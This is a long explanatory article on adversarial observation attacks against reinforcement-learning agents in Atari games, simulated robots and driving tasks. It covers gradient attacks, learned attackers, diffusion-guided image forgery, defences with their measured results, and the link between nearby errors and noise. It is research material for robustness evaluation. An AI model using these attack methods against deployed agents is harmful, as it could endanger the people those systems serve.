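# What adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning agents show about their reliability

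## What is an observation attack, and what is it taken to show?

An observation attack deliberately changes the input a trained agent receives without changing the world the agent acts in. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) demonstrated one on an agent that had learned to play Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. They altered the screen image so slightly that the original and altered images are identical in ordinary 8-bit form. The agent chose a good move when given the original image, but when given the altered one it missed the ball and lost the point.

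The agent was trained by deep reinforcement learning, which teaches neural networks to act. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and energy management among the method's uses, which is why people now cite a missed ball in a video game as evidence in arguments about reliability.

### How an agent learns to play Pong

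At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation from its environment and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the function that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An episode is one run from start to finish.

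The aim is a high return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the return as the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return.

In Pong, the true state is the game's internal record of the ball and the paddles, and the observation is the picture on the screen. The agent receives a reward of +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. The first player to score 21 points wins (*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, 2019), so the total reward for an episode lies between −21 and +21.

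In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) showed how a network can learn such games without being told the rules. They shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed in the last four frames together, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is going. For each available action, the network outputs a Q-value, an estimate of the return the agent would get by taking that action now and playing well afterwards. At first the agent moves at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random moves falls to one in ten, and otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

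The network learns by comparing its estimates with what happens next. Suppose it gives "up" a value of 0.50, the agent moves up, no point is scored, and the best action on the following screen has a value of 0.70. With γ = 0.99, the first estimate should have been about 0 + 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69, so the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between 0.50 and 0.69. Mnih and colleagues trained for ten million frames in this way, replaying moves from a memory of the most recent million. The same design beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

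That error covers only the screens the game produced during training, so it doesn't measure how the estimates behave on screens that are slightly different.

### The attack, stated exactly

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard formal definition. The environment is in a true state s, but the attacker shows the agent a false state ν(s), chosen from a permitted set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), and the environment then moves on from the true state s. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from a satellite position reading. A small error in the reading can steer the car into a wall.

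An observation attack differs from ordinary sensor noise because the attacker looks for the permitted observation that will reduce the agent's reward most. The usual mathematical model of imperfect sensing gives every observation a fixed probability in each state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) points out that under attack, those probabilities depend on the attacker's strategy.

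### How big is a small change?

Without some limit on B(s) the problem is trivial, since an attacker who can show the agent anything can obviously ruin its play. The limit usually takes the form of a perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon): the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a stated norm. A norm is a rule for turning many separate changes into a single size. Three are common:

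- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one input value.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like ordinary straight-line distance.
- The l1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Brightening all four by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in l-infinity, 0.2 in l2 and 0.4 in l1. Brightening just one pixel by 0.4 is a change of 0.4 in all three. The two changes are the same size in l1, but an l-infinity limit of 0.1 allows the faint overall brightening and not the single bright dot.

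The choice of norm matters a good deal in Pong, where the agent's input is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. An l-infinity limit of 0.001 lets the attacker shift each value by about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step, which nobody could see. Huang and colleagues set their other limits to match the overall size of that shift, about 0.17 in l2 and 28 in l1. But an l1 limit of 28 also allows the attacker to turn 28 values from fully black to fully white. When they attacked the Pong agent under an l1 limit, the best change was to paint a false ball below the real one. A person could notice that, so a change that is small by a norm is not always invisible.

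The same ε can also mean different things in different tasks. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the bound applies to each raw coordinate of a robot's observation, so the budget has to be set for each environment. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits are a poor match for real threats, but defend them because they are precise enough to make robustness claims testable.

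### What the attacker knows and what the attacker controls

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data. Knowing the network's weights, the attacker can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internal workings, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the network's architecture but not its weights.

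Authors do not always use these labels in the same way. Huang and colleagues call one of their attacks black-box, although the attacker knows the victim's architecture, training algorithm and training settings, and lacks only the random starting weights. The attacker trains a separate policy, finds a change that harms it, and applies that change to the victim. Under NIST's definitions, this is a grey-box attack. The 2026 attack on robot controllers requires much less. Its attacker has recordings of the task done safely and can read and alter the current observation, but has no access to the victim's weights.

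Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a system against an attacker who has full knowledge of it, because a system that withstands that attacker will also withstand an ignorant one, while the reverse is not always true.

An attacker's access to an agent is separate from their knowledge of it. To carry out an observation attack, the attacker must control the agent's inputs at some point between the world and the policy. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares this to intercepting a message and altering it in transit, and to spoofing a GPS or lidar (laser-ranging) sensor without seeing the original reading.

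An attacker may instead change the physical environment, for example by making a floor more slippery or a load heavier. The agent can then fail even if its observations are accurate, because its actions no longer have the effects they had in training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish attacks on observations from attacks on the environment. Some attacks have features of both. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car's lane-following policy, in which case a physical change would cause harm by altering what the camera records.

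Finally, the attacker may control only another player. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that this is often the realistic case, since a pedestrian can step into a car's view but cannot edit its pixels. They trained agents, called adversarial policies, solely to make one particular victim fail through legal moves. In one simulated game, a humanoid runner has to cross a line that another humanoid defends. A normal defender won 47% of games. The adversarial defender won 86% without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in odd positions. When the researchers replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of games against the same adversary. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed, although it never altered those observations directly.

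### Average case, worst case and off-distribution

Average-case performance is how well an agent does over typical situations, which testers estimate by running it a few hundred or a few thousand times and taking the mean. Worst-case performance is how well it does in the worst situation allowed, which random sampling is very unlikely to find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

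An attack replaces the random sampling with a search. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the one it found, but because the search is almost never exhaustive, a failed attack may only mean that the search was too weak.

Training for the worst case is also a different problem from training for the average. Wu and colleagues write the robust version as max over π of min over δ of J(π, δ), which means choosing the policy π with the highest expected return J under the most damaging permitted disturbance δ. Zhang and colleagues built a toy environment with three states in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing once an attacker swaps the states around, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns something. The case is artificial, because the attacker may substitute one state for another, but it shows that the best policy in the absence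 of an attacker won't necessarily perform well under attack.

"Off-distribution" means in conditions that differ from those the agent was trained on. The standard example is a robot that learns in a simulator and then has to work on real floors with real motors. The conditions don't have to involve an attacker or be the worst possible ones.

Calling an agent "robust" says very little without specifying what it is robust to. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) separate five things that can change: the starting situations, how states produce observations, how the system carries out its policy, how the environment responds, and the rewards. They conclude that doing well under one kind of change does not establish robustness under the others. In larger-scale experiments, reported in *RobustRLlib*,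 Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 273 settings to test 17 training methods designed for robustness. On average these methods did better than standard ones, but both groups got markedly worse as the changes grew, and the kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

### Three inferences

A successful attack directly shows only that one network, with one set of weights, is vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found the weakness in four games and under three training algorithms, so it is unlikely to be bad luck with a single agent. People also draw three much broader conclusions from such attacks, and each needs more evidence than a successful attack provides.

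One reading of observation attacks is that if tiny changes can break a policy, it cannot be trusted in conditions unlike its training. If an invisible change can flip the agent's action, the larger changes of ordinary use surely will. Carlini and colleagues make a similar claim, that weakness against norm-bounded changes almost certainly implies weakness in more realistic threat models. But a threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker, so extending their claim to fog or a worn motor requires a further argument. The opposing reading is that an attack searches for rare inputs, and an agent can fail on those but cope with inputs that are merely unfamiliar. Most of the victims did so when Gleave and colleagues set them against opponents that moved at random or lay limp.

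**Such failures defeat a safety case.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If that evidence consists mostly of ordinary test runs, one successful attack shows that the runs missed a possible failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard testing is very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. The opposing reading is that a safety case only has to cover its stated environment, so a failure that requires someone to edit the agent's inputs may be irrelevant where nobody can edit them.

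**Capability alone will not bring robustness.** Programs that play Go far better than any human have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat, and Carlini and colleagues note that small changes can often reduce systems with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. They call robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", meaning that gains in one need not bring gains in the other. The opposing view is that these failures come from gaps in particular systems' training, and that agents with broader experience and better judgment might close such gaps without being trained specifically to resist attack.

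## How easily do tiny input changes break a trained policy?

An attacker who can read the weights of an undefended policy can find a harmful input change using only a few times as much computing as the policy uses to pick an action. The standard tool is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy devised for image classifiers and Huang and colleagues applied to policies. It works because thousands of tiny input changes add up to a large change in the policy's output if they all push it the same way.

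### The fast gradient sign method

Take a function that simply multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results: g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The attacker may move each input up or down by at most ε. If η (eta) is the list of changes, the output moves by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Each term is largest when the change has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight, so the best attack is

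η = ε sign(w),

where sign(w) is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The output then moves by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε, most of the terms cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) movement is only ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The Pong agent has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by ε = 0.001, which shifts the output by 0.00001. An attacker who aligns the changes so that every shift goes in the same direction moves the output by 28,224 × 0.00001, or about 0.28. When the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by √28,224 × 0.00001, or about 0.0017. The aligned change is 168 times as effective, although both alter every pixel by the same amount. If the agent prefers "up" to "down" by a margin of 0.1, the attacker can easily reverse the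 choice, whereas random noise would need to have about 60 times its typical effect.

Aligning the input changes with the weights helps the attacker most when the weights are equal, and gains almost nothing when one weight is much larger than the rest. The advantage is also smaller when there are fewer inputs. With eight inputs, it is at most a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

A neural network isn't linear, but Huang and colleagues explain that deep networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions, so a straight-line approximation works for a short step. The gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each input, takes the place of the weights:

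η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for the observation and y for the policy's action probabilities. J is a loss that the attacker wants to raise. For an image classifier, J measures the error against the correct label, but a policy has no correct label. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the policy plays well and treat its most probable action as the right one. J is then the negative logarithm of that action's probability, so raising J makes the action less likely.

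Attacking an agent that learns Q-values requires one more step. The agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so a very small input change usually doesn't affect its choice, and the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore uses a smooth function called softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities, then calculates the gradient from those. The agent still chooses actions as before.

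A stronger variant, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and trims anything that exceeds the bound.

Experiments show the gap between aligned and random changes. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) tested a Pong agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm). It averaged 20.6 points undisturbed and 20.7 under random noise. Under a one-step gradient attack with the same limit on the size of the change, it averaged −18.5.

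### The 2017 results and the rounding problem

Huang and colleagues used FGSM to attack agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, the Q-value method, and with TRPO and A3C, two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly. They kept up to three of the best policies for each game and algorithm, and averaged the return over ten episodes. Perturbations with an l-infinity bound of 0.001, meaning that no input value changed by more than 0.001, cut the return by half or more in many cases. DQN agents were the most vulnerable.

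The attack also worked, though less well, when Huang and colleagues calculated the changes on a substitute policy trained with the same algorithm. Changes calculated on a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less damage, but they still lowered the return significantly in most games, especially at larger ε. So separately trained networks are vulnerable to some of the same input changes. However, these networks all had the same architecture, and none had any defence.

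A change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step (1/255), so rounding to the nearest step erases it. Nobody could make that change by painting a road sign, adjusting a screen or editing an 8-bit video stream. The attacker would have to alter the decimal numbers inside the agent's software, after it decodes and rescales the picture but before it passes the picture to the network. Anyone with that much access could probably replace the agent's action outright. The result at 0.001 is therefore better evidence of how the network responds to its inputs than of a likely attack.

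Rounding doesn't remove larger changes. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested image-based agents with changes of up to 1/255 and 15/255, which are one and fifteen full steps.

### Attacking a whole episode

Misleading an image classifier on one image doesn't affect the next image, but misleading an agent changes the state it has to act from next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations compound along an agent's path for this reason.

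Some of this weakness comes from the strategy a policy has learned and has little to do with how sharply its network reacts to small input changes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is better when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one may be better in fog. A policy can fall off the narrow bridge even if small changes in its observations change its actions only slightly. To avoid falling, it has to choose a route where small errors do less harm.

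An attacker can also choose when to interfere. In most frames of Pong, the ball is far away and the agent's move hardly matters. Sun and colleagues score each moment by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, and let their attacker interfere only when the gap is among the largest so far. With one version of their attack limited to a quarter of the steps, an undefended Pong agent that normally won 21–0 averaged −20.8. The same limit weakened the attack more against other agents. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the average score fell from 34.1 to 19.6 under the limited attack and to 1.2 when the attacker interfered at every step. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, also cites attacks that alter only selected frames and still damage long-run behaviour.

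An attack can do more harm by steering an agent toward a low score than by disrupting its preferred action at every step. Qiaoben and colleagues give an example on a small grid where one cell gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. The routes to both cells include the same move to the right from the same cell, so an attacker who disrupts that move keeps the agent from the penalty as well as the reward. Their attack first trains a separate policy to score as badly as possible, then alters the agent's observations so that the agent copies that policy. A Space Invaders agent that scored 509 without interference scored about 80 under the best attack on its preferred action and 0 under their attack.

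The worst attack has an exact definition. Zhang and colleagues built on the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In their state-adversarial version, the lowest value an attacker can force on a fixed policy π from state s satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

The attacker picks a false state ŝ from the permitted set B(s), and the victim then takes action a with probability π(a|ŝ). The environment moves from the true state s to s′ with probability p(s′|s,a) and returns the reward R. At s′ the attacker picks a false state again.

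This is a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's "action" is the false observation, its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and the victim, whose policy is fixed, is part of the environment. So an algorithm that can train an agent can also train an attacker. Four of the same researchers did this in 2021, as Nakanishi and colleagues recount, with an attack now known as SA-RL. The attacker must learn to choose every number in the observation, which is hard when there are thousands of pixels. A later attack, PA-AD, learns only which way to push the victim's action, then uses a gradient step to find an observation that produces that push.

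### What defences buy

The obvious remedy is adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding attacked observations to the training data made learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. One early attempt on Pong raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, out of a maximum of +21.

One proposed defence penalises the policy during training whenever a permitted change to the observation would shift its action probabilities. A theorem motivates the penalty. It shows that an attacker can reduce the policy's value by at most a constant times the largest such shift. This bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99 the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while no return can exceed 100 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities shift by less than about 1%. Training with the penalty has worked much better than the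 bound suggests.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state under attack, because protecting one state can mean giving up value in another. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, argue that this conflict disappears if the attacker may only make changes that leave the right action the same. The best ordinary policy is then also the best robust one, and the difficulty is finding it. When they trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, against the strongest attacker throughout, it scored 1,412 without an attack, compared with 5,048 after ordinary training. They argue that training against the strongest attacker gets stuck in poor but robust solutions, and their own method, BAR, uses a milder attacker.

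The table gives average returns for HalfCheetah and for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. PPO is the undefended policy. SA is trained with the penalty from Zhang and colleagues, RADIAL with a loss based on calculated limits on the network's output, and WocaR with an estimate of the worst return. At each step, the MAD attack pushes the action as far as possible from the original one. SA-RL and PA-AD are the learned attacks.

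| Task | Policy | No attack | Random noise | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | PPO | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | −213 | −69 |
| | SA | 4,780 | 4,983 | 3,759 | 1,443 | 1,551 |
| | RADIAL | 4,739 | 4,642 | 2,961 | 1,522 | 1,968 |
| | WocaR | 4,723 | 4,798 | 4,543 | 2,270 | 2,498 |
| | BAR | 4,837 | 4,741 | 4,729 | 3,894 | 3,181 |
| Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | PPO | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 719 | 336 |
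| | SA | 4,875 | 4,907 | 4,833 | 3,356 | 997 |
| | RADIAL | 2,531 | 2,170 | 2,316 | 426 | 1,353 |
| | WocaR | 4,226 | 4,347 | 4,373 | 2,385 | 1,064 |
| | BAR | 4,732 | 4,718 | 4,750 | 4,285 | 2,699 |

The undefended walker lost 3% of its return under MAD but 93% under PA-AD, so a tester who tried only MAD would have passed it. The defences help a lot, and most reduce return only slightly when nobody attacks, although RADIAL cut the walker's ordinary return by nearly half. None of them made the learned attacks harmless. Across the four robots that Li and colleagues tested, agents defended with BAR still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the worst attack.

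These bounds are far larger than the 0.001 used in the Atari experiments. The observations here are also short lists of physical readings, such as joint angles, so the combined effect of many small changes, as in an image's pixels, explains much less of the damage. More of it presumably comes from the dynamics, since a robot that has started to fall has few good actions left.

### Which defences held up in 2026

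*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested six defences much harder, using 2,328 learned attackers against each. On HalfCheetah, again at ε = 0.15, WocaR's score fell from 5,666 to −89. SA-ATLA, which trains an agent and a learned attacker in turns, fell from 5,401 to 343. SA fell from 4,903 to 3,796, and RADIAL fell only slightly, from 4,054 to 4,028.

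That is nearly the reverse of the table above, where WocaR withstood the learned attacks better than RADIAL did. Andam and colleagues rewrote every method from scratch, tuned each one, and left out the SA penalty that earlier work had often added to other defences. The two studies therefore tested different agents under the same names, and we can evidently infer little about an agent's robustness from knowing that it was trained with "WocaR". RADIAL's success also didn't carry over to other robots, and its worst returns were 859 on the one-legged Hopper and 543 on Walker2d.

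The paper's own method, Advis, had the best worst-case return on all three robots. It calculates how much a permitted input change could lower the probability of good actions, then reweights episodes recorded during training to estimate the return under attack, without training an attacker. Advis lost 14% of its return on HalfCheetah, 40% on Hopper and 53% on Walker2d.

The choice of attackers matters as much as their number. For each defence, Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 different combinations of settings and picked the strongest 5%. The strongest settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest against another. A new defence can therefore look robust only because the testers reused an attacker tuned for an older one. Averages can also mislead, as in one comparison of five agents where both the mean and the median return across attackers favoured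 an agent that failed catastrophically against a few of them. Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Testing the six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours for each robot, not counting the tuning.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) note in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* that adaptive attacks have followed several earlier defences. They instead propose a certificate, which is a proved lower limit on return.

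Some undefended policies withstand these attacks, however. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence on LunarLander, a landing game with eight numbers per observation, and Highway, a driving task with 25 numbers per observation. It averaged returns over perturbation bounds from 0 to 0.05 and divided the average by the undisturbed score. A LunarLander agent trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous controls, kept 59% of its score under PGD. On Highway, every undefended agent kept at least 96%.

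The Highway result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Mohan and colleagues used only gradient attacks that work one step at a time, and the undefended walker withstood an attack of that kind but failed against a learned attacker. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including a defence that cut the SAC driver's score by more than 80%. Most likely, the PPO driver hardly uses its observations, so altering them does not hurt it.

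The defences in this benchmark are filters meant to clean up an observation before it reaches the policy, and they sometimes did more harm than the attacks. One filter, which replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones, left the SAC agent on Highway with about 16% of its normal score, although the attacks alone had not lowered its score. Averaging the last three observations worked better on LunarLander, where it raised the SAC agent's score from 59% to 75% of normal, but on Highway it cut the SAC agent's score nearly in half.

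### Changing what the picture means

The attacks described so far alter the numbers in an agent's input within a norm bound. Sun and colleagues found that when the input is an image, these changes often leave its meaning intact. In a driving simulator, a PGD attack with a bound of 15/255 covered the picture in visible noise but did not move the pedestrians. Some recent defences exploit this by using a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, to reconstruct the true picture from the agent's recent observations.

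Their attack, SHIFT, uses the same kind of model against the agent. The attacker trains it on ordinary play to generate a plausible next frame from the preceding ones. During the attack, the gradient of the agent's Q-values steers the generated image towards one that prompts a bad action in the true state, while another network keeps the image realistic. One version stays close to the real scene and may delete a pedestrian from a crossing. The other builds a consistent false history, in which the car has already passed the crossing.

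Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT on five defended agents, including versions of SA and WocaR and two with diffusion-based defences. When SHIFT attacked at every step, all five lost badly at Pong, averaging between −14 and −21. In the driving simulator, none of the five averaged more than 21, compared with 40.3 for an undisturbed agent. On Freeway, an agent with a diffusion-based defence scored about 29 against norm-bounded attacks at 15/255, but only 10.6 against the false-history version of SHIFT. The defences did better when the version that stays close to the real scene could attack on only a quarter of the steps. In Doom, a shooting game, both agents with diffusion-based defences scored more than 60 under that limited attack, compared with 75 for an undisturbed agent.

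These tests strongly favour the attacker, which knows the policy and every defence, can practise in a clean copy of the environment, and sees the true state in real time while the agent sees only the altered version.

SHIFT also provides a different kind of evidence from FGSM. If a quarter-step change in brightness ruins a Pong agent, the fault lies in the network, because the picture still shows clearly where the ball is. But a careful human driver relying on a realistic picture from which the pedestrian had been removed would drive on too. Such an attack falls outside the restriction that Li, Lv and colleagues used to reconcile robustness with good play, because the right action for the false picture is no longer the right action for the road. Better training on a single camera feed cannot restore information the attacker has removed, so the agent would need another source, such as a second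 sensor that the attacker does not control.

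## Does a nearby failure predict failure under ordinary noise and changed conditions?

A successful attack proves that a harmful input lies close to a normal one. Image classifiers with harmful inputs this close usually also make errors under random noise. An attack is much weaker evidence that an agent will fail in fog, with a tilted camera or on a slippery floor, and an agent trained to resist attacks can handle some of those changes worse than an ordinary one.

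The main argument for a link between nearby failures and failures under noise comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that attacks and noise both expose the classifier's error set, which is all the inputs it gets wrong. The error rate in noise depends on how often a noisy input lands in that set, while resistance to attack depends on the distance from the original input to the nearest point in the set.

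### How an error rate fixes a distance

Take an image that a classifier gets right, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every input value. If the classifier is linear, a flat boundary separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. If μ is the error rate in noise and d is the straight-line distance from the clean image to the boundary, then

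d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. That probability is 1% at t = −2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. At σ = 0.1, a 1% error rate therefore means the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

The noisy images themselves lie much farther from the clean image, typically at a distance of σ√n, where n is the number of inputs. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, have 3,072 inputs, so with σ = 0.1 the distance is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. An attacker can reach the boundary by moving the image less than a twentieth as far, because the attack moves it straight towards the boundary, while nearly all the random movement runs parallel to the boundary. As with the fast gradient sign method, the attacker's advantage shrinks when there are fewer inputs.

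Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the nearest error, to 0.48. A classifier can therefore have an error close by and still fail very rarely.

The formula also works in reverse, giving an error rate from a distance, but only if the noise level σ is known. Suppose an attack finds an error at a distance of 0.23. If the boundary is flat, the error rate is 12% at σ = 0.2, 1% at σ = 0.1 and less than two in a million at σ = 0.05.

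Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For several classifiers, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time on each image, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. In one example, noise at σ = 0.08 made a classifier label a panda "miniature poodle" one time in a thousand. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. However, an attack allowed to produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error can be a poor guide to how near another kind is.

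### The inequality runs one way

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result without assuming that the boundary is flat. If noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit.

If the error rate is 1% under noise with σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images must lie within 0.23 of an error. No training method can change that without lowering the error rate. The theorem bounds the distance from noisy images, so it doesn't directly limit how far a clean image is from its nearest error.

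An error close to a clean image doesn't imply that errors are frequent under noise, even though frequent errors do imply that some are close. For example, a classifier's only errors could fill a small ball of radius 0.05, centred 0.2 from a clean image. An attacker can reach the ball by moving 0.15, but a noisy image, typically 5.54 away, will practically never land in it. Experiments are needed to tell whether real networks have such isolated errors. The fit that Ford and colleagues found suggests that nearby errors in image classifiers mostly belong to larger regions, which noise also reaches.

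If nearby failures predict failures under ordinary noise, adversarial training should help with noise too, and on CIFAR-10 it did. It raised average accuracy across a standard set of image corruptions from 76% to 81%. Accuracy under shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in low light, rose from 59% to 83%. But accuracy fell from 86% to 55% under the most severe loss of contrast, and from 77% to 44% in the heaviest fog.

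A starker exception, with handwritten digits, shows that good results under attack don't guarantee good results even in noise. An adversarially trained classifier got 78% right in Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary one, and 28% right in "pepper" noise, compared with 81%. It had apparently learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes but doesn't help with large ones.

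All these measurements come from image classifiers. A policy's errors also have consequences over time, which the distance formula leaves out.

### Small risks over many steps

A policy may act thousands of times in a run, and one unrecoverable mistake can end the run. If each step has probability p of such a mistake and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 0.0001 and T = 10,000, that is 63%.

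The table combines this calculation with the distance formula, for a flat boundary and σ = 0.1.

| Error rate per step | Distance to nearest error | Chance of an error in 10,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 0.001% |

A policy whose nearest error is 0.37 away will probably fail during the run, while one whose nearest error is 0.48 away almost certainly won't. A tester who measured only those distances would think the two policies were about equally fragile.

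The 63% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is plausible for sensor noise that changes at every step but not for a lasting fault. Suppose one robot in ten thousand has a misaligned camera that makes every step fail, and the rest never fail. The average error rate per step is still 0.0001, but the chance that a given robot fails is 0.01%. Agents can also recover from many mistakes, including most wrong moves in Pong.

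### Rotation, blur and brightness in Atari games

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents that had learned five Atari games with a version of the Q-value method. Korkmaz compared an optimised attack, calculated from each policy's network, with simple changes that require no knowledge of the policy. These included rotating the picture by 1.4 to 5 degrees, shifting it by up to two pixels in each direction, and blurring it slightly.

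The table shows the percentage of the score lost, where 100 means that the agent fell to the game's minimum score.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimised attack | 98 | 45 | 100 | 93 | 57 |
| Brightness and contrast | 97 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 66 |
| Blur | 98 | 64 | 100 | 95 | 59 |
| Rotation | 100 | 64 | 99 | 94 | 58 |
| Shift | 99 | 87 | 100 | 94 | 62 |
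| Perspective change | 100 | 87 | 100 | 97 | 62 |
| Compression artefacts | 98 | 88 | 96 | 80 | 58 |

The simple changes did about as much damage as the attack, and more in JamesBond. Evidently, an Atari agent can fail even when no attacker has access to its weights.

This comparison has several limitations. The attack looks for the smallest change that switches the agent's action, which isn't necessarily the change that lowers the score most. Its 45% result in JamesBond comes from only ten runs and has a standard error of 23 percentage points. The strength of each simple change differs from game to game, which suggests that Korkmaz also did some searching for settings that did damage. Finally, an emulator draws the playing field in exactly the same place every time, so the agent had no reason to learn to cope with a one-pixel shift. A robot's camera would normally provide such variation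 during training.

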